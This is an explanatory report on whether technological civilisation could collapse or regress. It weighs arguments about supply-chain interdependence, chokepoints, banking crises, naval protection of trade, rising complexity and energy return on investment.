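# Could technological civilisation break down or regress? Supply chains, energy, skills and the dependence on global trade

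## What collapse and regress mean, and how modern goods are made

Technological civilisation is the way of life of societies that rely on machines, and on the industries that build and repair them, for food, water, power and medicine. No country makes everything it uses. A hospital in Kenya may depend on scanners from Germany and drugs from India, and the German and Indian factories depend on suppliers of their own. Some writers think a society is likely to fall back because its technology depends on too much else. Others reply that industrial economies have lost important inputs before and found ways round the loss. They disagree partly about facts and partly because scholars use the word "collapse" for rather different things.

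### Collapse, regress, stagnation and recession

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) helped found the academic study of collapse, treats it as a political process in which a society loses a substantial part of its social and political structure within a few decades. His explanation, that complexity takes more and more resources to maintain, belongs to the argument about energy. The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), defines collapse as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time.

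Tainter's definition requires the loss to be rapid and Diamond's requires it to last, so some cases meet only one of them. A region that loses half its people over three centuries has collapsed by Diamond's definition but not by Tainter's. A state that breaks up in ten years while its farms and workshops keep operating has collapsed by Tainter's definition, but by Diamond's only if the loss of political structure lasts. The end of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century is the usual example of both. Together, the two give a workable definition of collapse as a rapid and lasting loss of a society's complexity, often with a large fall in population. Complexity means the number of different roles and institutions in a society, and the arrangements that connect them.

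Many archaeologists dislike the word "collapse" and prefer "transformation". The Maya, a standard example of collapse, support their view. The kings of the southern lowlands lost power and people left the great cities, but Maya farming and languages survived, and several million people speak those languages today. Because a political order can vanish while most of what people know how to do survives, it makes sense to keep a separate term for the loss of technology.

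Technological regress is the loss of the ability to make or run something that a society could once make or run. Clerks in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. After the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, the script went out of use, and Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet about four centuries later. Regress begins when people want the thing back, would pay for it, and still can't produce it. It differs from giving something up, as airlines did when they retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003, mostly for financial reasons, though passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in 1990.

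Stagnation is milder, because technology stops improving but nothing already achieved disappears. The cruising speed of ordinary airliners, for example, has barely changed since the 1960s, though they now burn much less fuel. A recession does less lasting damage than stagnation, though it hurts more at the time. The American recession of 2007 to 2009 cut output by about 4 per cent, and by 2011 output had passed its old peak. Even the Great Depression, which cut American output by roughly a quarter between 1929 and 1933, did not erase technical knowledge such as how to build a car, and output passed its old peak within another few years.

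A collapse differs from a very bad depression at least as much in how long it lasts as in how deep it is, and a generation is a natural cutoff. For twenty or thirty years after a factory shuts, some of its engineers are still alive and some of its machines can be repaired. After that, anyone restarting production would have to relearn how to do it. This report is concerned with losses that last longer than a generation and affect things many people depend on, such as electricity, fertiliser or antibiotics.

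### A pencil and a toaster

The argument that a rich economy at peace could suffer such losses usually starts from how little any one person knows about making ordinary things. The classic statement is *I, Pencil* (1958) by Leonard Read, who founded an American organisation that campaigns for free markets. He wrote the essay in the voice of a pencil tracing its family tree. The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon. Miners in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, dig the graphite. The factory mixes it with clay from Mississippi, bakes it for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit and treats it with a hot mixture that includes wax from Mexico. The eraser rubs out marks with a rubber-like substance that chemists make by reacting rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies with sulphur chloride, and it also contains pumice from Italy.

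Each of these depends on other goods and workers. The loggers need saws, the saws need steel, and the logging camp needs cooks and coffee. Read concludes that millions of people help make a pencil and that no one knows how to make one alone, not even the president of the pencil company. In his *Introduction* to the essay (1999), the economist Milton Friedman stresses that no central office gives these people orders and that some of them have never seen a pencil. They respond to prices and wages.

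Read meant all this as a case against government planning. He was impressed by how smoothly the arrangement worked and did not ask what happens when a piece goes missing. He does assert that neither the miner nor the logger "can be dispensed with", but the later history of the pencil suggests we shouldn't read that too strictly. Pencils were still on sale when the essay's publisher reissued it four decades later, although the publisher noted that some of the manufacturing details and place names had changed. A pencil maker needs graphite, but it doesn't have to come from Ceylon.

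Half a century after Read, the British design student Thomas Thwaites tested the claim about knowledge by trying to make an electric toaster from raw materials he had dug up himself, as he describes in *The Toaster Project* (2011). He began by taking apart the cheapest toaster he could find, which cost £3.94. It had 157 parts, or 404 counting every strand of wire and every layer inside the electronic components. He estimated that it contained at least 38 different materials, including 17 metals and 18 plastics, and thought a chemist might find more than a hundred.

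That was hopeless, so Thwaites cut the list to five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. Toasters normally heat bread with a wire of nickel and chromium, but extracting chromium produces a poisonous by-product, and he found that an alloy of copper and nickel would also work. He made the pins of the plug from plain copper instead of brass.

He nearly failed to make even five materials. He built his first furnace from a chimney pot, some hair-dryers and a leaf blower, and ran it by a fifteenth-century method, according to a passage from his website quoted by Marketplace (2009). The iron was too impure to use. He then turned to a 2001 patent on industrial smelting. In an interview for Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he said he finally made workable iron in a microwave oven after trying different crucibles, timings and charcoal mixtures. Ore was also hard to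 find. Several of the British mines he visited had closed because they were no longer profitable, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, and at one that had become a visitor centre he took his iron ore from a display case. After nine months, 1,900 miles of travel and £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, he had an object that "kind of toasts bread". He concluded along the way that nothing can be made from scratch.

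Thwaites's project is good evidence about individuals but poor evidence about a town of fifty thousand, let alone a country. He was one amateur with a deadline, and he thought that with a few more attempts he would probably have got the old furnace to work. He also had a professor of mineral processing to advise him, a patent to read and a microwave oven to use, none of which a person truly alone would have. He could not reproduce a £4 appliance, but he did make something like a toaster with five materials instead of 38.

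### Intermediate goods

Cedar slats, graphite and heating wire are intermediate goods, which producers buy to make other things. The World Trade Organization's *Information note on trade in intermediate goods* gives as examples crops used in processed food, textiles used in clothing, and metals. The firms that sell such inputs to one another form a supply network. A supply chain is one path through that network, such as the path from the graphite mine to the stationer's shop. People often call the whole network a "chain", which makes production sound more fragile than it is, because a network may have many routes through it.

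Estimates of these goods' share of world trade vary. *Key statistics and trends in international trade 2024* (Alessandro Nicita and Ksenia Koloskova, 2025), a report from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, puts them at around $10 trillion in 2023, or about 43 per cent of trade in goods, with unprocessed materials classed separately. The WTO, which leaves fuels out of the total, gives 47 per cent for the second quarter of 2023. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, says "intermediate products" make up about 60 per cent of global trade. It may also be counting raw materials as inputs, which would make its figure higher.

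A related measure is trade within global value chains, meaning production whose stages take place in several countries. Victor Stolzenburg's WTO post, *Rewiring global value chains in a changing global environment* (2026), puts this at 46.3 per cent of global trade, slightly below a peak of 48 per cent in 2022, while UNCTAD's *Top trends redefining global trade in 2026* (2026) puts it at nearly two-thirds. The two bodies must define such trade differently. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of what crosses borders seems to be used to make other products.

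Figures for goods also leave out most of what firms buy from one another. UNCTAD estimates that services such as finance, logistics and information technology made up 71 per cent of the world's intermediate inputs by 2022. A factory can stop because a payment fails or a software system goes down, even if it has every part it needs.

Specialisation is the reason for all this buying and selling. A firm that makes only resistance wire can afford better machines than a toaster company could justify, because it spreads their cost over millions of toasters. That is how the Argos toaster came to cost £3.94. The drawback is that the toaster company no longer knows how to make wire, and the country that imports iron ore lets its mines close. Supply chains have also grown longer through recent shocks. The average number of production stages has risen in many economies since 2020, which the *Key Messages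 and Findings* of the Global Value Chain Development Report 2025 attribute to disruption and the rerouting of trade.

None of these percentages measures danger directly. A firm that buys its bolts abroad could often buy them locally at a slightly higher price. The effect of a cut-off depends on how long the buyer could wait, how many other sellers there are, and whether the buyer could manage without the goods.

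### Stocks, chokepoints and essential inputs

How long a firm can wait for a delivery depends on its inventories, the stocks of materials and parts it keeps on hand. Stocks tie up money and space, so in the decades after the Second World War Toyota developed a system in which parts reach the assembly line shortly before workers need them. Manufacturers across the world copied this system, known as just-in-time delivery. A plant that holds five days' worth of a part can keep running if its supplier stops for three days, but if the supplier stops for thirty days, the plant will stand idle for twenty-five.

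Firms do, however, build up stocks when they see trouble coming. In 2025, as American tariffs rose, importers ordered early, and The Independent reported American inventories at a record level in dollars, though some of that would reflect higher prices. Nicita and Koloskova attribute part of the 2023 slowdown in intermediate goods trade to large stocks left over from 2022. Stockpiling works best for goods that keep and against shocks that people can see months ahead. It helps much less with electricity or with vaccines that have a short shelf life, and it gives firms time to respond but doesn't replace the supplier.

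Once stocks run down, the number of other sellers matters. A chokepoint is a single route, supplier or country through which most of the trade in something passes. It may be a strait, a canal or a mineral deposit. The *Key Messages and Findings* single out cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2023, battery makers used 70 per cent of the world's cobalt. But about 70 per cent of exported products come from a fairly diverse set of sources, and about 30 per cent come from highly concentrated ones, according to OECD figures reported by the Baltic Exchange.

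A chokepoint does the most harm when an essential input passes through it, meaning one that a producer cannot operate without, however small its share of the cost. Car makers have halted assembly lines because they lacked cheap semiconductors. A toaster cannot work without a heating element, but the nickel-chromium alloy was not essential, because another alloy would do. Much of the argument about collapse depends on cases like the alloy, where a part looks irreplaceable until somebody has a strong reason to find a substitute.

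### Four positions and what divides them

Some writers argue that growing interdependence itself leads to collapse, because finance, power, transport and production now rely on one another so closely that a large failure in one would bring down the others before anyone could repair it. Others expect a slower decline, as societies use more of their energy to obtain energy and spend more of their income maintaining what they have built. A third view is that skilled knowledge can be lost even in prosperous times, because much of it passes only from one practitioner to the next and disappears when practitioners retire without successors. Many economists hold instead that industrial economies adapt, because a shortage raises prices and gives every user a reason to economise, substitute or look for a new supplier, so losses are expensive but seldom permanent.

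A person could hold two or three of these views at once. The views differ on a few questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that no substitution is possible. Suppose heating elements make up 2 per cent of a toaster factory's costs and deliveries fall by a tenth. At zero elasticity, the factory makes a tenth fewer toasters. If something else works nearly as well, the loss is closer to a tenth of 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent of output. The first loss is fifty times the second, and much of the disagreement between pessimists and economists comes from different assumptions about how easily inputs can be replaced.

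A cascading failure is one that causes further failures in whatever depends on the failed part. People agree that cascades happen but disagree about whether they usually grow or die out after a few steps as stocks and alternative suppliers absorb them.

A society could slowly lose skills that few people practise, or the energy it needs to keep the whole system running and repaired. Either loss could go on for decades without any dramatic event and leave the society less able to cope when one came.

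The last question is whether people can reverse a loss with the machines, books and skills that remain. Thwaites believed he could have smelted good iron in a chimney pot after a few more tries. It is much less certain that a country could restore its production of steel, fertiliser or microchips while its trading partners were in equal trouble.

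## The view that growing interdependence leads to collapse

When every country's factories depend on every other country's, there may be nobody able to help after a major breakdown. David Manheim develops this worry in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020). He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He doesn't think the danger is critical yet.

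Manheim's main example is the farm. A farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped work, but a farmer could borrow a horse from neighbours, whose horses were unlikely to go lame at the same time. A modern farm may rely on satellite positioning, specialised chips and distant servers that control how much water each field gets. If the servers fail, many farms lose control of their irrigation at once. Manheim also imagines a dairy farm that keeps its stock records online and can't feed its cows when the service goes down, because nobody knows what to order. This example seems somewhat exaggerated, since farmers can check the barn themselves. Still, neighbours who all rely on the same server can't do much to help one another when it fails.

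Manheim's hypothesis adds to one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2019. According to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom's idea is that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly gets destroyed unless people take extraordinary precautions. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are harmless, grey ones do some good and some harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim argues that a civilisation could draw only white and grey balls and still fall, because the accumulated technologies themselves become unstable.

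The remedies also differ. Bostrom considers preventive policing and ways of making people's motives less varied, so that nobody uses the deadly invention. Neither would help in a fragile world, which can collapse without anyone intending harm. Manheim wants more research funding for technologies that make systems sturdier, though he agrees with Bostrom that global governance and limits on technology could reduce the risk.

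### What has to be true of a single system

The hypothesis depends on three assumptions about how individual systems develop, and Manheim accepts that it would fail if any of them were false in the ways he describes.

He assumes that new technology will keep trading robustness for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. Spare equipment costs money, so firms get rid of it. Programmers merge pieces of code that do the same job, which usually means fewer bugs but lets a single bug do damage everywhere that code is used. In an ecosystem, several different species often do the same job, and a disease that kills one spares the rest. A machine's backup is usually another copy of it, with the same weaknesses.

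However, engineers can build in redundancy, and often have. Manheim concedes that computer networks are not fragile in this way, and that spreading a computation over many machines arguably makes it both cheaper and more robust. But he argues that engineers protect against the faults they expect and trim backups to the minimum their reliability target allows, which leaves systems exposed to unexpected faults. This is only partly convincing, because a network that sends data around any broken link works whether a flood or a digger broke it. Manheim would consider his view refuted if robust technologies of this kind won out in all critical systems.

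The hypothesis also requires that resources never become so plentiful that societies can afford backups for everything. Manheim says it would fail in the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", where output far exceeds demand. He contrasts this with a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which simulated human minds compete so fiercely that no surplus remains. Both are far from present experience, and societies can afford some backups without being able to afford them all. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency already have to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, which a poorer world could not have paid for.

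Manheim's argument also requires at least some weak points to be hard to spot in advance. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a single pigment factory, car makers that thought they had spread their risks discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought from it. Research he cites on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. But a buyer who knows about the pigment factory can look for a second one. If societies could find weak points cheaply enough to keep up with new ones, Manheim says, they could replace expensive general resilience with a few well-chosen backups, and his argument would lose its force.

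He then adds that the hypothesis could hold even if most systems were sturdy, as long as people rely on a few that are fragile enough to start a cascade. This makes the hypothesis more plausible and much harder to refute, since a critic now has to show that no critical system is in bad shape.

### The arithmetic of necessary parts

Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that needs every one of its parts. Let F_i be the chance that part i fails in a given year. The chance that it survives is 1 − F_i. If failures are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that all N parts survive, so the chance that the system fails is

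1 − ∏(1 − F_i), with the product taken over all N parts.

A system that depends on many parts can fail often even if each part is reliable. Suppose each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and any single failure stops the system. A system with 100 parts then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of failing that year, and one with 1,000 parts has about a 63 per cent chance.

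If each of the 1,000 parts has an independent backup, the probability that a part and its backup both fail in the same year is 0.1 per cent times 0.1 per cent, or one in a million. The chance that any of the 1,000 pairs fails is then about 0.1 per cent, so doubling the equipment has cut the risk by a factor of more than 600. But if every backup shares a cause of failure with its original, so that the two always fail together, the risk returns to 63 per cent. Even if only one failure in ten also disables the backup, the risk is almost 10 per cent.

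So the number of parts matters less than whether the backups are truly separate. The formula also treats any failure as fatal, with no allowance for stocks or repairs. Power grids and food supplies have far more than a thousand parts and do not break down completely in most years, so either few of the parts must be essential in this strict sense, or most must have some backup.

### From breakdown to collapse

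Manheim sets three further conditions for a system that stops to count as having collapsed. One is that people cannot return to something simpler. Farmers scrap old equipment, and old techniques are lost when older workers leave. Old software often runs only on a new computer, inside a program that imitates the old one, so people who fall back on it still need the new computer.

But a society that loses a complicated system may not have to go back to the one its grandparents used. It needs a replacement that works, and this can be a different technology rather than an older one, as Thwaites's substitute heating wire was. How often societies have found such replacements is a historical question.

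Collapse also requires failures to be rare, because people would stop adding to systems that broke often. When failures are rare, people may build four or five steps past the last safe point before anything goes wrong, and by then the earlier versions are gone. A natural objection is that small failures are common and people learn from them. For example, after the 2003 blackout cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards for the American grid compulsory. Manheim thinks such moderate repairs can backfire because they make failures less frequent without ruling them out, which gives systems longer to grow and become entangled before the next failure. Similarly, putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood build up, which can fuel a large one.

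In *From Regions to the World*, the historian Stephen Davies (2024) reaches a similar view by studying past crises. Earlier collapses were regional, and other civilisations carried on. He argues that today's integration makes a general crisis less likely but much more severe, and recovery from a true collapse unlikely. However, a century without a general crisis would fit both his argument and the opposite view, that people have become better at preventing disasters. To distinguish them, one would have to check whether the failures that do occur are getting larger relative to the economy and taking longer to repair.

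The remaining condition is that failures either trigger one another or share a cause. Manheim admits that without it, several huge failures at once would be "vanishingly unlikely". He points to an outage at Salesforce, which briefly halted work in sales departments across several industries because they used its software. He also cites Spectre, a family of security flaws in processors. Buying from two chip makers didn't protect against it, because different manufacturers' processors all used the same technique to predict which instructions would come next.

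A larger case occurred in July 2024, after he wrote, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on several continents. The update was a common cause of the kind he describes, and technicians had most of the machines working again within about a week.

Other firms can stop a failure from spreading by replacing the lost output. When Hurricane Katrina shut Procter & Gamble's coffee plant in New Orleans in 2005, Americans did not run out of coffee, because rival roasters filled the gap. The company hurried to reopen partly because rivals were replacing its coffee. This kind of substitution works when rivals have spare capacity and the same storm hasn't hit them. Researchers can use supply-network data to measure how far failures spread between firms.

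### Why firms buy too little resilience

Manheim calls resilience a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A firm that keeps spare capacity pays the whole cost, while its customers, and their customers, get much of the benefit. A firm also can't lose more than everything it has. If a company worth £10 million has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost other people another £90 million, its owners would sensibly pay up to about £100,000 a year to remove the risk. That figure leaves out other people's losses, much as a polluter does when deciding how much to pollute. Counting those losses, removing the risk is worth £1 million a year to society as a whole.

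Competition doesn't obviously fix this. Manheim notes that many markets are consolidating, and that in 2007 large, complex banks spread danger when they were supposed to diversify risk. Governments provide some resilience through fuel reserves and bank capital requirements, and large customers can write reliability into their contracts. Manheim's argument is sound, but it concerns how much resilience there is, while the hypothesis depends on resilience declining over time. A society could spend too little on backups every year and still become slightly safer.

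### Perrow on why safeguards can fail

Backups have another drawback, which the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorts dangerous technologies by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways operators may not foresee or even notice. The second is tight coupling, where there is no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so when it stops people can usually see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can last for years without closing the others.

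A nuclear power station has both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, a control panel light made it look closed, and operators who thought the reactor had too much water cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argues that such accidents are inherent in the design. More alarms and safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the others. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The calculation with 1,000 backups leaves out this risk because it assumes that a backup can do no harm.

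Other researchers replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do hazardous work with remarkably few accidents. Their crews train constantly, report near misses, and let whoever is closest to a problem act on it. Perrow himself thought better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. But a long safe record would not refute him, because he used "normal" to mean that accidents are built into a system, not that they are frequent. A critic would have to show that designers can rule out unforeseen interactions in a system that stays both complex and tightly coupled.

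Applying his theory to a whole economy is also a stretch. An economy is surely complex in his sense, but warehouses and rival suppliers give it slack that a reactor lacks. Just-in-time delivery removes some of that slack, and the most detailed scenario of global collapse depends heavily on there being little left.

### Korowicz's banking crisis

David Korowicz, a physicist who works on large-scale risk, developed this scenario and set out its main claims in Resilience's *Trade Off* (2012), during the euro crisis. Alice Friedemann's *Korowicz* reproduces about half of the full study. The scenario begins when a government, perhaps Spain's, defaults on its debts. Savers in other weak countries rush to withdraw their money. Banks that hold those governments' bonds become insolvent, and the authorities close them while they prepare a new currency. Shops can't pay their suppliers, so supermarkets,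 pharmacies and petrol stations run out of stock within days.

The trouble crosses borders because exporters won't ship goods if they doubt they will get paid. Banks normally remove that doubt with a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once documents show the goods are on their way. When frightened banks stop issuing these letters, factories in healthy countries go short of parts, close, and fail to repay their loans, which weakens the banks further.

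Firms can draw on their stocks at first, which hides the damage. Once stocks run out, closures spread exponentially, because every firm that shuts makes it more likely that another will lack something it needs. Korowicz likens essential inputs to the nutrients in Liebig's law of the minimum, a nineteenth-century farming rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. He thinks the crisis could be extremely hard to stop after as little as ten days and irreversible after as little as three weeks, as firms go bankrupt and idle equipment decays. He also thinks central banks would fail to rescue the system, because interest rates were already very low and printing unlimited money would destroy people's trust in money.

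One real episode supports his view. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, banks held back letters of credit, and the Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of shipping bulk cargo, fell by 93 per cent. Economists writing for VoxEU also describe how problems in credit and production made each other worse then. But the index measures prices, and the quantity of goods traded fell much less, by about 12 per cent in 2009, before recovering the next year.

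Some of his other numbers look inflated. He says that letters of credit pay for over 90 per cent of international shipping, but a committee of central bankers estimated in 2014 that they covered about a sixth of world trade. He calculates that 34 billion supply-chain interactions lie behind a car by multiplying 15,000 parts by 1,500 twice, which counts the same steelworks and screw factories many times.

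Korowicz is astounded by how little goes wrong, and he grants that the world economy is very good at repairing local damage. He says Argentina soon returned to growth after its default because the world around it was stable. His argument for collapse depends on a shock so large and so central that no healthy economies remain outside it.

Greece came closer to his scenario in 2015, when the government shut the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Most shops stayed stocked, and output for the year barely changed. He could fairly answer that Greece is small, kept the euro and got new loans from its neighbours. Ireland's main banks closed for about six months in 1970, and people paid one another with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Ireland's economy was simpler, and publicans often knew whose cheques were good, but the episode suggests that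 people can improvise credit faster than he allows.

A newer model from the Complexity Science Hub simulates how supply failures cause firms to default on their bank loans. In the model, losses passed from bank to bank increase the systemic financial risk posed by individual firms by 12 to 28 per cent. This makes a bad shock worse but not uncontrollable, although loan defaults are only part of what Korowicz fears.

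Korowicz would be wrong about irreversibility if banks in several large economies stayed shut for more than three weeks and production then recovered, but no such closure has happened. His predictions about timing have been poor. He expected a catastrophic shock within the decade, partly because he believed that oil production was about to fall. American output, which he described as in decline since 1970, has since passed its 1970 peak. His later paper *Catastrophic shocks through complex socio-economic systems* applied the same method to a severe influenza pandemic, so the experience of Covid-19 is a partial check on it.

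### Zeihan and the sea lanes

Long supply chains all depend on the sea as well as on banks. In *The End of the World is Just the Beginning* (2022), the geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan argues that they can exist only while the United States Navy protects them. He describes a deal that the United States offered its allies after the Second World War, in which the US Navy would "protect the commerce of all" and the American market would be open (quoted in Doughty, *Navy Good, Future Unraveling*, 2023).

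In *The End Of The World Is Just Beginning For Shipping* (2022), the shipping journalist and captain John Konrad explains that once shipowners no longer had to worry about attack, they competed on cost. They built enormous ships and ran them slowly to save fuel, although slow ships spend longer in dangerous water and huge ones put more cargo at risk at once. Insurers charged very little because losses were rare. On this account, without the navy these ships would be unsuitable, insurance would be unaffordable, and goods that depend on parts from four continents would be impossible to make. Zeihan expects America to lose interest because it has plenty of food and fuel. In other parts of the world he foresees famine and blackouts, with inputs too scarce "to make modernity possible" (quoted by Econlib).

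The historian Bret Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, defends part of this view. He argues that when no major naval power has been committed to keeping the seas open, pirates and states beside narrow straits have tended to disrupt trade, and that no other country currently has a navy that could take over this role. He puts trade at a quarter to a third of world economic activity and says that losing a third of everyone's income would be about twice as bad as the Great Depression. The comparison is rough, because trade figures count an imported part again when it leaves the country inside a finished car, and because people would make some of the missing goods at home. On the other hand, losing an essential input could reduce output by far more than the input's price.

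The best reply to Zeihan is that other countries also want the sea lanes open. Noah Smith, in his *Book Review*, argues that China's navy could already crush piracy, and that China has strong reason to help because a breakdown of trade would ruin it. A coalition including India, Japan and European states might also share the work. Smith adds that Zeihan underrates substitution. Zeihan called cobalt essential for electric car batteries just as manufacturers were switching to a type without it. World trade fell by half as a share of output in the 1930s, and warring empires then disrupted shipping for years, but living standards outside the areas of fighting did not fall back to those of 1870.

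Zeihan, in *Does China Have a Succession Plan*, replies that China's one established overseas base, in Djibouti, depends on active American help and on countries such as India and Vietnam letting Chinese ships pass. This is a fair objection if China acts alone against everyone's wishes, but a weaker one if it escorts cargo its neighbours also want.

Smith doubted that America would really withdraw, and this part of the review now looks weaker than the rest. Devereaux describes an apparent American turn away from freedom of navigation. Paul Krugman's *When Hyperglobalization Meets Chaos* worries that a world full of chokepoints can no longer count on the United States as guarantor. Other states have begun to respond. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Saudi Arabia called for a maritime coalition to protect shipping in the Red Sea, according to PBS News Hour's *How shipping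 risks from Ukraine and Iran wars are converging* (2026). The system that replaces American protection may be worse. Shipping authorities from 18 countries have warned of a "two-tier" system at sea, with shadow fleets operating alongside ordinary shipping, according to Sasha Rogelberg's *The global economy as we know it* (2026).

Zeihan claims that long supply chains are possible only under American protection. This would be false if they ran for years without it, even at higher cost. His own account of the Gulf crisis already describes a good deal of adaptation. In *One Step Closer to an Oil Crisis*, he says that emergency reserves, extra production elsewhere and lower demand offset the oil shortages of mid-2026, though he warns that the world has used about a third of its cushion.

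## The view that energy limits and upkeep costs bring decline

A society could decline without a bank run or a blockade if it had to spend more and more of its income on maintaining what it already had. Joseph Tainter attributed decline to the rising cost of solving problems. He wanted an explanation that didn't depend on people's character, whereas older writers, as *mapping out collapse research* recounts, tended to think that cultures rose through toughness and fell through decadence.

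### Tainter's argument

Tainter argues that societies become more complex to solve problems. A kingdom attacked by raiders, for example, raises an army, then hires tax collectors to fund it and clerks to check the tax collectors. All these people need food but don't farm, so the society must find the energy to support them. In Rome that energy came mostly from grain and fodder, and today it comes mostly from fuel.

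Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that societies generally become more complex in response to problems and then have to find the energy to deal with them. The usual assumption is that societies choose to become complex because they have energy to spare. Tainter concludes that conservation alone can't make a society last, because new problems will keep arriving.

People try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each further step tends to achieve less. Suppose a kingdom's first 10,000 soldiers save 30,000 tonnes of grain a year from raiders and eat 10,000 tonnes, a net gain of 20,000 tonnes for the farmers. Another 10,000 soldiers eat the same amount but save only 12,000 tonnes more, which raises the net gain to 22,000. A third 10,000 save only 6,000 tonnes more, and the net gain falls to 18,000. The return on the latest addition, which economists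 call the marginal return, has fallen from 3 tonnes saved per tonne eaten to 0.6. The whole army still saves more grain than it eats, but the farmers would be better off with only the first 10,000 soldiers.

Rulers can't easily disband the other two-thirds while the raiders are still there, so they raise taxes and run down their reserves. When a bad harvest or a bigger invasion comes, they have nothing left to meet it with. Provinces and peasants who get little from the state have little reason to save it, and Tainter notes that some Roman provincials welcomed the barbarians. Collapse can even be a sensible choice for the people who live through it. The anonymous reviewer in *Your Book Review* calls it "a response to declining marginal returns on investment in complexity".

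Tainter doubts that a single modern country could collapse this way, because its neighbours would prop it up or take it over. In his view, a modern collapse would have to involve many countries at once.

### Roman silver and American patents

Rome is Tainter's main case. Its early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing their own citizens. Once there were no rich neighbours left to conquer, they had to pay the army and the officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors who couldn't cover the cost put less silver in the coins. The standard silver coin was nearly pure under Augustus but contained less than 5 per cent silver by about AD 270. In 301 Diocletian capped the price of wheat at about 200 times its second-century price. He and his successors also enlarged the army and the bureaucracy, and taxes became so heavy that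 some farmers abandoned their land.

The coins are good evidence that the Roman state was short of money but weaker evidence about why. An epidemic that began in 165, decades of civil war and falling output from the Spanish silver mines would all also have left it short of money. The eastern half of the empire kept an elaborate bureaucracy, yet its gold coin held its value for about seven centuries and it outlived the western half by almost a thousand years.

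Tainter (2006) answers the eastern case in *Social complexity and sustainability*, which describes complexity as something that can help a society last or prevent it from lasting. Some societies collapse, others simplify in time, as he thinks the eastern empire did in the seventh century, and others find new energy and keep becoming more complex. This fits the history better than a rule that complexity always ends in collapse, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Nobody can measure beforehand which of these outcomes a society is heading for, because there is no common unit for a government's complexity and the benefits it brings.

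For the modern world, Tainter relies partly on evidence that research is becoming less productive. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he showed in 2010 that the number of American patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while teams of inventors grew larger. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported a steeper decline. They calculated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

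However, a patent from a large team may be worth more than one from a lone inventor, and chips kept improving because companies could afford the extra researchers. Falling returns slow progress, but they lead to decline only if the cost of new solutions grows faster than the income that pays for them. The economic historian E. L. Jones, who reviewed Tainter's book when it appeared, found its treatment of present-day production costs "unconvincingly dire".

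*Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes*, an essay by a critic of economic growth, questions the first step of the argument, that complexity comes mainly from efforts to solve real problems. Courts and bureaucracies also grow because the people in them benefit. If that is the main cause, a society under pressure might be able to shed a good deal of complexity without much loss. The essay also points out a problem with Tainter's remedy. He recommends securing new high-quality energy, but that takes research, which he thinks has falling returns too.

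### Energy returned on energy invested

Whether a society can afford its complexity depends on how much energy remains after it has paid for getting the energy. Drilling rigs burn diesel, and factories use heat and electricity to make solar panels. The American ecologist Charles Hall popularised a measure of this, energy return on investment or EROI, which is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. If a well delivers 20 barrels for every barrel's worth of energy that goes into it, its EROI is 20, and one-twentieth of its output has to go back into producing more. The share left for everything else is

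1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share left for society | Total output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

Producers could make up for a fall in EROI from 20 to 10 by raising total output by about 6 per cent, but a fall from 4 to 2, also a halving, would require them to raise it by half. Researchers call this steep loss of net energy at low EROI the net energy cliff. Writers on collapse often cite the decline in EROI from the very high values of early oil fields, but we can't judge how much that decline matters without knowing how close to the cliff we are now.

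Hall has suggested that a society needs oil with an EROI of at least 3 at the well just to refine the fuel and drive a lorry on it, and considerably more to support schools and hospitals. The figure of 3 follows from fairly simple accounting. The higher figures are less certain because they rest partly on the observation that countries with more net energy tend to be better off, but wealth also lets countries buy more energy.

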